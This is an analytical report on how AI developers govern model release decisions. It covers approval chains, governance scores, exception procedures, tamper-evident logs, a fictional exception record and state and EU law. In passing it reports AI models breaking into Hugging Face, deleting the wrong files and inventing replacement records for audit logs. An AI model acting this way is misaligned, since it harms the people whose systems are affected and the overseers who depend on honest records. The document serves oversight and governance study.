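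Before a deployment went ahead, they had to send their decision, the safeguards report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that elects some of Anthropic's directors. This early notice is an advantage over OpenAI's chain because the directors can object before the model is released. However, neither the board nor the trust had to approve the decision.

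Risk managers often distinguish a "first line" of people who make decisions from a "second line" of people who advise and challenge them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to. An officer who approves releases and also oversees compliance with the policy is partly checking their own decisions. Anthropic anticipated part of this problem. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously to the officer, but complaints about the officer's own conduct go to one or more directors. According to the version history on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026), the company added more reporting channels in February 2026, along with a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and published the change in March.

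Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of the company's deployed models. Anthropic mentions no change of approvers in its summary of the rewrite, but that is weak evidence that their roles stayed the same. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it, which leaves the decision to executives.

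Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. These powers, especially the approval of reviewers, make it harder for executives to control what the trust knows, but they do not include a veto over a release. If an external review went badly, the trust could press the executives or eventually elect different directors, but by then the model might have been in use for months.

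### The other companies

The remaining five companies describe their chains in less detail, though Amazon has one of the clearer reporting rules. If an evaluation shows that a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, the evaluation team must report it to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Two of these people are outside the part of the company that built the model.

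Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, and its internal audit covers the framework. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not define that officer's role in these decisions. Meta refers to a leadership team and says it consults outside experts "where relevant". Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and xAI's procedure for approving a release is vague.

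The table lists these chains together. The entries for Anthropic and the last five companies are based on Stelling and colleagues' reading of 2025 frameworks, which some companies have since revised. A dash means the researchers identify no one in that role in their discussion.

| Company | Evaluates | Recommends | Decides | Can reverse | Receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety research staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors | Board committee has access to the process; staff can request summaries; public gets results of major releases |
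| Anthropic | In-house staff | No standing body; staff and outsiders give feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | — | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment; public gets summaries |
| Google DeepMind | In-house staff | — | Unnamed governance bodies | — | Government authorities, which Google "aims" to inform of some severe risks |
| Amazon | In-house evaluation team | — | Senior leadership | — | Senior vice president for model development, chief security officer and legal counsel |
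| Microsoft | In-house staff | — | Designated senior executives | — | Public gets capabilities, limitations and risk classification |
| Meta | In-house staff | Outside experts "where relevant" | Leadership team | — | Public gets model documentation |
| xAI | In-house staff | — | — | — | Public gets some risk information |

The column for reversal is nearly empty. Where it shows a dash, the board can still overrule its executives under ordinary company law. But a board is unlikely to intervene in time if it has no stated role in the process, no committee that follows it and no right to early notice.

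### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

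Most companies were furthest behind their best peers in governance. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 75%. The researchers suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist in other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

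The next table shows the overall governance score and three of its components. A challenge function is a person or body that can contest management's decisions.

| Company | Governance overall | Release decision procedure | Challenge function | Board risk oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
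| Amazon | 21% | 75% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 75% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 50% or more | 10% or less | 10% or less |

Most of these companies have written down how they decide, but few have written down how anyone can contest the decision. OpenAI, for example, received 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for challenge. The researchers point out that its leadership can decide without the committee. The lower score seems fair, and it was still the highest any company received for challenge.

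The scores rate written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight because its framework lets the board reverse decisions, but the score doesn't show that the board has ever done so. Anthropic's scores predate version 3.0 of its framework and the trust's new powers. G42, an Emirati company, came second in governance with 38%, but that result deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

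### Advice, vetoes and signatures

Reviewers who can only advise have to persuade the executive to stop a release. A veto lets them stop it themselves, which protects better against a reckless executive, but it may make them too cautious because they tend to take the blame if a model they approved causes harm and seldom bear the consequences of a needless delay. An executive who finds the veto intolerable can also appoint more agreeable reviewers or narrow the range of models that need a review, and either move is harder to notice than an open override.

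One compromise is to let reviewers veto a release until a board committee has heard both sides and decided whether to lift the veto. This would prevent reviewers from blocking a model forever and the executive from proceeding alone. OpenAI's committee has a similar power to delay a release, as the company described it in 2025, but the reviewers cannot trigger the delay themselves.

The choice may also affect legal liability. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company whose framework lets the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice can argue that an override complies with the framework. That argument would be harder to make if the framework required the reviewers' consent.

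Companies can also require more than one signature. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a model that should stay in-house and a 10% chance of blocking one that is fit for release. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 4% of the bad models are approved, but 19% of the good ones are blocked. With five reviewers, any of whom can block, the figures are about 0.03% and 41%.

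Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same report and work for the same employer. If the underlying test was faulty, they may make the same mistake, and the second signature then adds almost nothing. It adds more if the signatories have different information or interests. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer bring some of this variety, but only if both must agree and the officer can refuse without risking their job.

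Approvers from separate companies are less likely to overlook the same problems. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above an agreed level of capability before either company could deploy it. Such a board lets each partner check the other, but only if both submit their models, and Microsoft allegedly bypassed the board in one case.

The figures for five reviewers also show why rules that let many people stop a release work best when the stop is short. A company could let any senior evaluator or security engineer pause a release for three days, after which only a designated body could extend the pause. A mistaken pause would delay the release by three days, and a justified one would give the company time to look at the evidence. The power to approve a release would stay with a few people. Among the twelve companies, NVIDIA comes closest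 to this, with risk management teams that have authority to intervene, although it does not specify who is on them. Anthropic and OpenAI let any employee raise a concern, but doing so does not hold up a release.

### Who the reviewers work for

Reviewers who depend on the product side for pay or promotion have a reason to go along with a launch. Formal independence from the product teams only partly solves this if they still depend on the person they advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, draws on leaders from across the company. But the chief executive or a delegate chooses its chair, appoints its members and can replace them after a year, so a member who often recommends delay has no guarantee of another term.

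Stelling and colleagues describe some alternatives. G42 has a governance board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. None of their titles suggests responsibility for product sales. Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the final decision to the board of directors or its risk management committee. Its evaluators therefore have to convince people outside daily management, but directors have less time and technical knowledge, and may approve whatever management proposes.

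At Amazon, the senior vice president who receives the evaluation report runs the team that built the model, and so understands it well but also has the most to gain from its release. The security chief and the lawyers receive the same report, which makes a bad result harder to hide but does not give them the power to act on it.

### Whether the chief executive should decide

Executives have a reasonable claim to the final decision. If a committee of twelve approves a harmful release, each member can blame the others, but a chief executive who signs alone is clearly responsible. Executives can also act fast. If a model proves dangerous outside working hours, someone has to be able to shut it off without calling a meeting. OpenAI has a fast-track procedure in which the chair of its advisory group coordinates an immediate response with the leadership.

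The chief executive is also aware of things that safety reviewers may miss. OpenAI's advisory group focuses on severe harm in a few areas, so it might recommend holding back a model with strong hacking abilities. An executive may know that hospitals and banks need the same abilities to repair their software, or that a rival is about to release a similar model with weaker protections. Either fact could affect whether holding the model back makes anyone safer.

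But the chief executive also sees the revenue forecast. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing faster than its own, ETV Bharat reported in August. Even an honest executive may be tempted to read an ambiguous result as a pass. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

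A view of the whole company does not guarantee good judgement about a model either. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July because the company had underestimated what it could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). This looks like an honest error, so it is weak evidence about conflicts of interest. But it suggests that senior people at a leading developer can be wrong about their own model, which is a reason to want someone with the standing to disagree with them.

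The arguments for executive power are much stronger for stopping a release than for forcing one through. Speed matters when a model is causing harm, but a new model can usually wait a week. Executives are accountable only if others can find out about their decisions and punish bad ones, so a chief executive who overrides the reviewers without informing the board is hardly accountable. And the executive can explain the wider considerations to the board in a memo.

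It makes sense to let the chief executive block any release, or approve one that the reviewers support, without anyone else's consent. Releasing a model against the reviewers' advice should also require the consent of a person or body that does not owe its position to the chief executive. The main objection to giving the board this role is that directors also care about the company's value and may be slow or poorly informed. However, they would see only the disputed cases and could ask for an outside opinion.

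OpenAI could adopt this rule without creating a new body. Its leadership would send the advisory group's objection and its own reply to the Safety and Security Committee, and the release would wait until the committee agreed in writing. A weaker version would let the release go ahead if the committee had not replied within five working days. That would prevent a slow committee from blocking a release indefinitely, but a dangerous model could be released because the committee was too busy to respond.

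## Granting an exception and recording it

When a model fails a check, its developer can repair it and test it again, release it to fewer people or with fewer functions, grant an exception, or hold it back. Established risk management covers most of these options. Ziosi and colleagues describe a process in which a developer adds protections and reassesses the risk. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more protections, halts the deployment or recalls a model already in use. This process does not provide for releasing a model with a known failure, so a company that wants to grant exceptions has to set the terms itself.

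### Choosing a response

Repair is usually the best response when staff know why the model failed, because it leaves the rule intact and protects every later user. But it takes time, and a hurried repair can break something else. For example, a classifier retrained to catch more attacks may start blocking ordinary questions or miss attacks it used to catch. The retest should include related checks the model had already passed, and should count towards the limit on tries.

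Limiting a release works when the danger depends on who uses the model or what it can access. If the safeguards fail to block requests for hacking help, the developer can turn off the model's ability to run code or admit only customers whose identity it has checked. OpenAI lists identity checks, usage limits and gradually widening access among its possible safeguards. These measures help less when a model misbehaves unprompted, because even an honest customer may not be able to stop it from deleting the wrong files.

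Whether a smaller release needs an exception depends on how the developer wrote the requirement. A pilot with forty vetted laboratories complies if the requirement applies only to public release. If it covers any use outside the company, the pilot needs an exception, and the vetting becomes one of its compensating controls. OpenAI noted in its 2023 framework that restricting deployment to trusted parties could itself effectively lower the risk, so it might never have recorded such a release as an exception.

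Holding the model back makes sense when nobody can explain the failure or when the harm would be permanent. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has a particular reason to wait, because it can't withdraw them later. It can't enforce an expiry date on an exception, so any exception it grants is permanent in practice.

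Few cases justify an exception. A developer should grant one only when its staff understand the failure, can't repair it in time and have a substitute protection that works. Waiting must also cause some harm beyond lost sales, such as leaving hospitals exposed to an attack that the model could help stop. If the test is faulty, the developer should fix it and run it again, since a waiver would leave everyone as uncertain about the model as before.

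### What other fields ask for

Information security teams have long written exceptions for equipment that can't meet a rule. Suppose a hospital requires staff to install security updates within 30 days, but the manufacturer of one of its scanners no longer issues any. The security team might let the scanner run for another six months if technicians cut it off from the internet and a named manager orders a replacement. Under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, a company can use a substitute protection, called a compensating control, only if it serves the purpose of the original requirement and goes beyond what the standard already requires.

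American bank regulators took a similar approach to the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. Under their 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to avoid using a model with significant deficiencies, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the bank lacked the data to validate a model before using it, it was supposed to document this, tell senior management and add compensating controls.

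The regulators withdrew that guidance in April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces the replacement, which the Fed expects to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, describes the replacement as risk-based in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement doesn't apply to generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The older terms are sensible, so AI developers can borrow them, but developers can't present them as a current rule for banks, let alone for themselves.

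### The terms of a sound exception

An exception should quote the exact requirement that the model missed, along with the limit and the result. This is hard to do when the standard is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's safeguard standard for High capability "super vague" and finds it unclear what level of assurance would be enough. With such a standard, nobody can tell which part is missing and waive only that part.

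The exception should also apply to only one configuration and lapse if the developer changes the weights, the classifiers or the tools. Otherwise, staff may use an exception granted for a model with a known weakness to release a later model whose weaknesses nobody has examined. Zeloni and colleagues apply the same principle to their checks of AI judges.

A request for an exception should include the evidence for and against granting it. OpenAI's 2023 framework required a summary of such evidence from anyone who proposed a change to the rules, and departing from the rules should require at least as much. In safety-critical industries, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the justification often includes showing that the operator can't reasonably reduce the risk any further before deployment. This is hard to show three days before a launch, because a two-week delay would often reduce the risk.

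The person who wants the launch can write the request but should not approve it. Someone else should check on release day that the compensating controls are switched on, because the approver has usually seen only a plan. OpenAI already calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure once a model has High capability, and requiring more than one approver would suit exceptions too.

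### Choosing compensating controls

A compensating control should cover the same route to harm as the protection it replaces. Ziosi and colleagues describe a looser principle from established risk management, "globally at least equivalent", which lets an operator accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Using this principle at an AI gate would be unwise because there is no agreed way to weigh a weaker biology safeguard against a stronger cybersecurity one. An executive could therefore justify almost any exception by pointing to an improvement in another area.

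Safety standards also rank protections by how reliable they tend to be. Changing the design comes first, then adding a guard, then giving people information, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For an AI model, switching off the function that caused the failure would rank above adding a classifier, and a classifier would rank above a line in the terms of use. OpenAI's staff are supposed to decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. A substitute safeguard needs the same treatment, because otherwise the approver is accepting a measured failure without evidence that the substitute works.

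An exception that relies on human review must also be small enough for the reviewers to handle. Suppose forty laboratories each hold 250 conversations a day with a model, and a classifier flags 3% of them for staff to read. Reading those 300 conversations at four minutes each takes 20 hours a day, which requires about three full-time reviewers. With 400 laboratories, the company would need 25. If the exception doesn't limit the number of laboratories, the control can fail while still in place, because staff have more flagged conversations than they can read.

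A reviewer who reads a conversation the next morning can ban the user but can't take back the answer. To prevent harm, the reviewer has to approve the response before the user receives it, which slows the product and costs more. Automated controls also use resources. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A company under pressure may be tempted to drop such a control once the launch has gone well, so the exception should end if the company removes the control.

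### Expiry and early termination

An exception should expire automatically on a set date, because a busy team that has to remember to switch a function off may leave it on for months. Anyone who wants more time then has to request it, with new evidence and an explanation of why the repair is late. If a company has renewed a thirty-day exception eleven times, the exception has lasted almost a year, and by then the company should decide openly whether it still wants the rule.

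The exception should end early under some conditions. To define them, staff can take the kind of foreseeable conditions that OpenAI records when it accepts a risk and turn them into measurable triggers, such as one confirmed harmful response or a review queue longer than four hours.

A trigger works best if uncertainty leads to a stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes such a rule for security alerts at OpenAI. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company halts the process that caused it. If staff had to confirm the danger first, the process would keep running until they did. False alarms will interrupt legitimate work, but customers who accept an exceptional release can accept interruptions.

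### Break-glass access

Some emergencies leave no time for a request and a review. Many organisations prepare for them with break-glass access, named after the pane of glass over a fire alarm. For example, a doctor who isn't assigned to an unconscious patient can open the patient's record at once without approval, but must enter a reason. The system alerts the privacy office and logs what the doctor reads, and the hospital always reviews the access afterwards.

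The same arrangement would suit the emergency in annawang's proposal, in which a repaired version of a harmful model hasn't finished its tests. Two people from a short list could release one named checkpoint for 48 hours, and the system would notify the board's safety committee when they did. Meanwhile, the safety reviewers would run the missing tests. If the repaired version failed them or the 48 hours ran out, the developer would take both versions offline.

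A commercial launch would not qualify for an emergency exception, because lost sales are not an emergency. Stopping a model should take fewer steps than granting an exception, and one on-call engineer should be able to do it.

The people who grant exceptions also need practice. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how the company's responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority and focused on continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. Red-teaming can show whether a classifier withstands attack, but it gives executives little practice in deciding under pressure, with incomplete information, whether to use an emergency override.

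### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no general procedure for exceptions, but one clause lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

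The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds beyond what people can already do. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model in a few minutes, a strict classifier at OpenAI does little to stop the attacker but still blocks students and security engineers who ask similar questions for good reasons. Setting conditions in advance also has some merit, because a company that improvised under competitive pressure might lower its safeguards without telling anyone.

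The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). One objection is that the least careful developer could set the standard for the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 45% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether that condition holds. If several companies adopted the same clause, one reckless release could give all of them a reason to weaken their safeguards at the same time.

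The marginal argument also assumes that the models are interchangeable. OpenAI's model may reach many more people, or it may be good at a step where the rival's is weak, so an attacker could combine the two. Several small adjustments, each harmless by itself, could add up to a large one. The clause also has no expiry date, and OpenAI has not committed to restoring the old level if the rival withdraws the model that justified the adjustment.

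OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's release without invoking the clause or making the public acknowledgement. Its Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough, so it could decide that weaker safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk because a rival's model is already available. OpenAI could close this gap by treating any use of a rival's release to justify weaker safeguards as a use of the clause.

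Under the terms above, the clause permits a change of rule more than an exception, because it requires no approver outside the normal chain and no substitute protection, and it can apply to a whole area of capability. Its best feature is the public acknowledgement, which lets outsiders contest the judgement. In late 2026, OpenAI called for shared standards that would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage (InfoCom, 2026). Such standards would give a company less reason to weaken its own safeguards when a rival's are weak.

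### The fast track

The fast track in OpenAI's 2023 framework sped up the review of urgent risks without waiving any threshold or test. The Preparedness team could request it in the rare case that a severe risk developed rapidly, for instance because staff had learned something new about a model's safety. The Safety Advisory Group would then process the team's report urgently.

OpenAI's fast-track procedure is useful because a warning about a model already in use shouldn't wait for the next scheduled meeting. But a quick review may miss something, and OpenAI doesn't commit to a fuller one afterwards. Using the fast track because a product is running late would be a misuse. The 2025 version keeps the procedure and limits it to a rapidly developing "risk of severe harm", but no longer specifies which team may request it.

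### What the record should contain

Risk management standards require organisations to record the results of a risk assessment and have them reviewed at the right level, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and some laws now impose similar duties. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, but OpenAI still calls that an aspiration.

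A safety case is an argument that the model is safe enough, while an audit trail lets a reviewer reconstruct how people reached the decision, including what they knew and what they rejected. A company can have a persuasive safety case and a poor audit trail, for example if staff wrote the case after the executive had already decided.

The record starts with the version of each evaluation and the model's identifier, which should cover the whole configuration. It should also include the raw results of every run, even abandoned ones. Zeloni and colleagues label evidence as observed, declared, inferred or missing, and they require staff to explain how each gap affects the decision. Both practices are useful for exceptions, which people tend to request when they haven't had time to gather all the evidence.

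Reviewers should file their recommendation before the decision-maker responds to it. If they later change their minds, the record should keep both versions so a reader can ask what happened in between. Anyone who disagrees should state the objection in their own words, because a chair's summary may soften it. If everyone agrees, each reviewer should sign a statement saying so. Otherwise, a reader won't know whether an empty field means agreement or an omission.

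The decision-maker then signs the decision, the reasons for it and its expiry date. Each step needs its own time stamp so that a reviewer can check whether the reasons were written before the release and could have guided the decision. Reasons written afterwards may only be an attempt to justify it.

The last field, the outcome, is easy to forget. OpenAI may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed". An exception needs a retrospective even when nothing has gone wrong, because its approvers should check whether the prediction they made was right. A month without incidents may mean that the controls worked, or only that nobody attacked the model.

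### Logs that expose later edits

The record is of little use if someone can quietly rewrite it after an incident. Developers can keep it in an append-only log, where staff can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. If the outcome contradicts an earlier prediction, for example, staff add a new entry and leave the prediction as it was. OpenAI lists a similar measure, an uneditable database of everything an AI agent does, among its possible safeguards against misaligned models.

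An administrator may still find a way around the permissions, so the log should also make tampering visible. The usual method is to link the entries with hashes. A hash function, $H$, turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The fingerprint of each entry, $e_n$, also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

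where $\|$ means that the two pieces are joined together. Suppose a log has eight entries, and someone later changes the third from "reject" to "approve". The third fingerprint no longer matches the text. If the person replaces it with a correct one, the fourth no longer matches, and so on to the end.

Someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints so that the log still looked consistent. To prevent this, the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can later compare it with the log. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the log's contents. Entries are protected only after the fingerprint leaves the company, so if it goes out every evening, someone could still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon.

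Zeloni and colleagues' gate stores a separate fingerprint for each run, which can expose a change to the test data but not the deletion of a whole run. Linking each log entry to the previous one would expose a deletion, because removing an entry breaks the chain. AI models also shouldn't be able to write to the log freely, because OpenAI's auditor agents have caught models inventing replacement records.

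Linked hashes show whether an entry has changed since someone made it, but not whether it was true or gave the real reasons. If a chief executive approves an exception because an investor called, but writes that the risk is low, the log will preserve the false reason. The log also can't reveal a test that nobody logged. Developers can reduce this problem by having the testing software create an entry when a run starts, before anyone sees a score. An abandoned run then leaves a start entry without a finish, which somebody has to explain.

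### A worked record

The following record is fictional, as are the company, Larkfield, and its model, Heron 3. Larkfield planned to launch the model on Thursday, 11 March 2027, but the model missed a threshold that Monday.

| Field | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 3, checkpoint 41,800, with a fingerprint of the weights, classifiers, instructions and tools |
| Requirement | Rule C-7: before any release outside the company, automatic safeguards alone must keep the success rate of hacking attacks below 2%. The one-sided 95% upper bound counts, with at least 1,500 new prompts per configuration |
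| Evaluation | Cyber attack set, version 6.2, first of two permitted tries, Monday 8 March, 14:10 |
| Raw results | Without the code tool: 12 successful attacks in 1,500 (0.8%, upper bound 1.3%), pass. With the code tool: 42 in 1,500 (2.8%, upper bound 3.6%), fail. All transcripts attached; no abandoned runs |
| Cause | The classifier checks single files and misses harmful code that the model spreads across several |
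| Responses considered | Repair takes about ten working days. A public launch without the code tool meets C-7. Holding the tool back from everyone would leave 20 security firms without it during a current attack on hospital software |
| Request | Head of product asks for the code tool for those 20 firms only, Tuesday 9 March, 09:30 |
| Compensating controls | A stricter classifier flags more responses, and staff must approve each flagged one before the firm receives it. Each firm may make 150 requests a day. In a test with 600 new prompts, 3 attacks succeeded (0.5%, upper bound 1.3%) |
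| Missing evidence | Nobody tested the staff reviewers on a night shift, so they may miss more attacks at night. The test was smaller than C-7 requires |
| Recommendation | Safety reviewers support the exception by four votes to one, Wednesday 10 March, 15:20 |
| Dissent | "Vetting the firms won't help if someone steals one of their accounts. I would hold the tool back." |
| Decision and reasons | The chair of the board's safety committee approves, Wednesday 10 March, 19:05. The attack on hospitals is under way and the controls worked in the test. In response to the dissent, a stolen account will end the exception |
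| Signatures | Head of product, five reviewers and the committee chair. A security engineer confirms that the controls are on, Thursday 11 March, 08:10 |
| Expiry | Thursday 25 March, 09:00, when the tool switches off automatically |
| Early end | A harmful response reaches a user; fewer than two staff reviewers are on duty; a firm reports a stolen account; the configuration changes; the attack on hospitals ends |
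| Outcome | A firm reported a stolen account on Friday 19 March at 16:00, and an engineer switched the tool off for all firms at 16:22. The thief had made four suspicious requests, and staff had withheld all four responses. The repaired model passed on Wednesday 24 March, with 14 successful attacks in 1,500 (0.9%, upper bound 1.5%) |

Most of the launch needed no exception, because the model met the rule without the code tool, and Larkfield released that version to the public on time. The head of product may well have preferred to release the full product to everyone, but the compensating control depended on staff reading responses, and Larkfield could staff it for only a small group.

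The exception also depended on the wording of C-7, which counts only automatic safeguards. The good result with human reviewers therefore could not turn the failure into a pass. If Larkfield had left out the word "automatic", a manager could have argued that 0.5% was well below the limit. A larger test might then have produced a pass, with no exception, no expiry date and no written dissent.

A critic could still object to the decision because the test of the controls had fewer than half the prompts that the rule requires, and the staff who took part presumably knew it was a test. The committee chair also approved the exception less than four hours after receiving the recommendation. The dissenting reviewer was right about the stolen account, and the damage might have been worse if the thief had used it at night.

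All of these objections rest on facts in the record. The record doesn't show whether the head of product telephoned the reviewers on Tuesday evening, or whether any of them would have voted differently if the launch had been a month away. An investigator would have to ask the reviewers, who can be identified by their signatures.

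## Opening the decision to regulators and outside reviewers

An internal record helps outsiders only if someone can make the company disclose it. In the European Union, a regulator can ask a developer why it went ahead with a release. California and New York require developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, but companies can keep most of their reasoning about a particular release private. Independent researchers have recently gained more access than the public, but each group had to negotiate its own terms.

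### Reasons for proceeding in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act contains little on how a company should decide whether to release a model. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out a procedure, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

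A signatory to the Code writes a safety framework and then a Model Report for each model, which it normally has to send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, including its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the developer made the decision and whether outsiders had any input. A chief executive who overruled the safety reviewers would struggle to describe the decision honestly without mentioning them. But the Code doesn't specifically ask for the reviewers' recommendation, so a developer could write that "leadership decided after internal review" and add more only if the AI Office asks.

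Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least once a year and send the result to the AI Office. The assessment must list any times the company didn't follow its framework and explain why. This is close to a compulsory list of exceptions, but it wouldn't have to include an executive's decision to release a model against advice if the framework allowed such decisions.

Developers keep these documents for ten years, and the public sees little of them. Signatories publish summaries only to the extent that outsiders need them to assess or reduce systemic risk.

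A developer that departs from its own framework breaches the Code, but the AI Office can fine it only for breaching the Act. The Office would have to argue that the departure also meant the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly. If it succeeded, it could fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or recall one. A company that hasn't signed the Code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

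### When breaking your own rule breaks the law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

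Whether an override is lawful depends on whether the framework requires the reviewers' consent or only their advice. Similarly, a written exception is a violation only if the framework doesn't provide for exceptions. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less, and SB 53 does little to prevent this, although a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

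A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Most developers already put this information in a system card. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. None of these documents has to include the reviewers' recommendation or any dissent.

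SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. This could matter more in practice than the duty to comply. An outsider may find it hard to prove that a company's safeguards failed a standard like "sufficiently minimize", but easier to prove that the company never ran a test it claims to have run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's model closely, so large developers there will also have to publish a framework and comply with it, and any departure from it will be a violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is trivial for companies of this size, and the publicity of a lawsuit probably deters them more. OpenAI may be experiencing this in the case that California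 brought in November 2026 over what ITPro reports as some 80 incidents.

Regulators in both states depend mostly on what companies report, unless an employee or journalist reveals something. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), one supporter of the bill was AVERI, an organisation founded in January 2026 to promote AI auditing. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. An auditor can find a departure that nobody reported, which would be useful to a board or an insurer even if it never led to a fine. The audits will reveal more about overrides if auditors examine individual release decisions than if they only confirm that a company has a procedure.

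### Proposals to displace the state laws

Federal legislation could remove these duties. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz was pushing for a federal law that would pre-empt state AI rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted at the time that supporters of an earlier moratorium on state laws had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate.

In autumn 2026, somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and campaigns for tougher scrutiny of AI companies, the bill would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. In his reading, this would undo most of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

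The federal government could stop a company from training a model, but the Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case and take it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to establish an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

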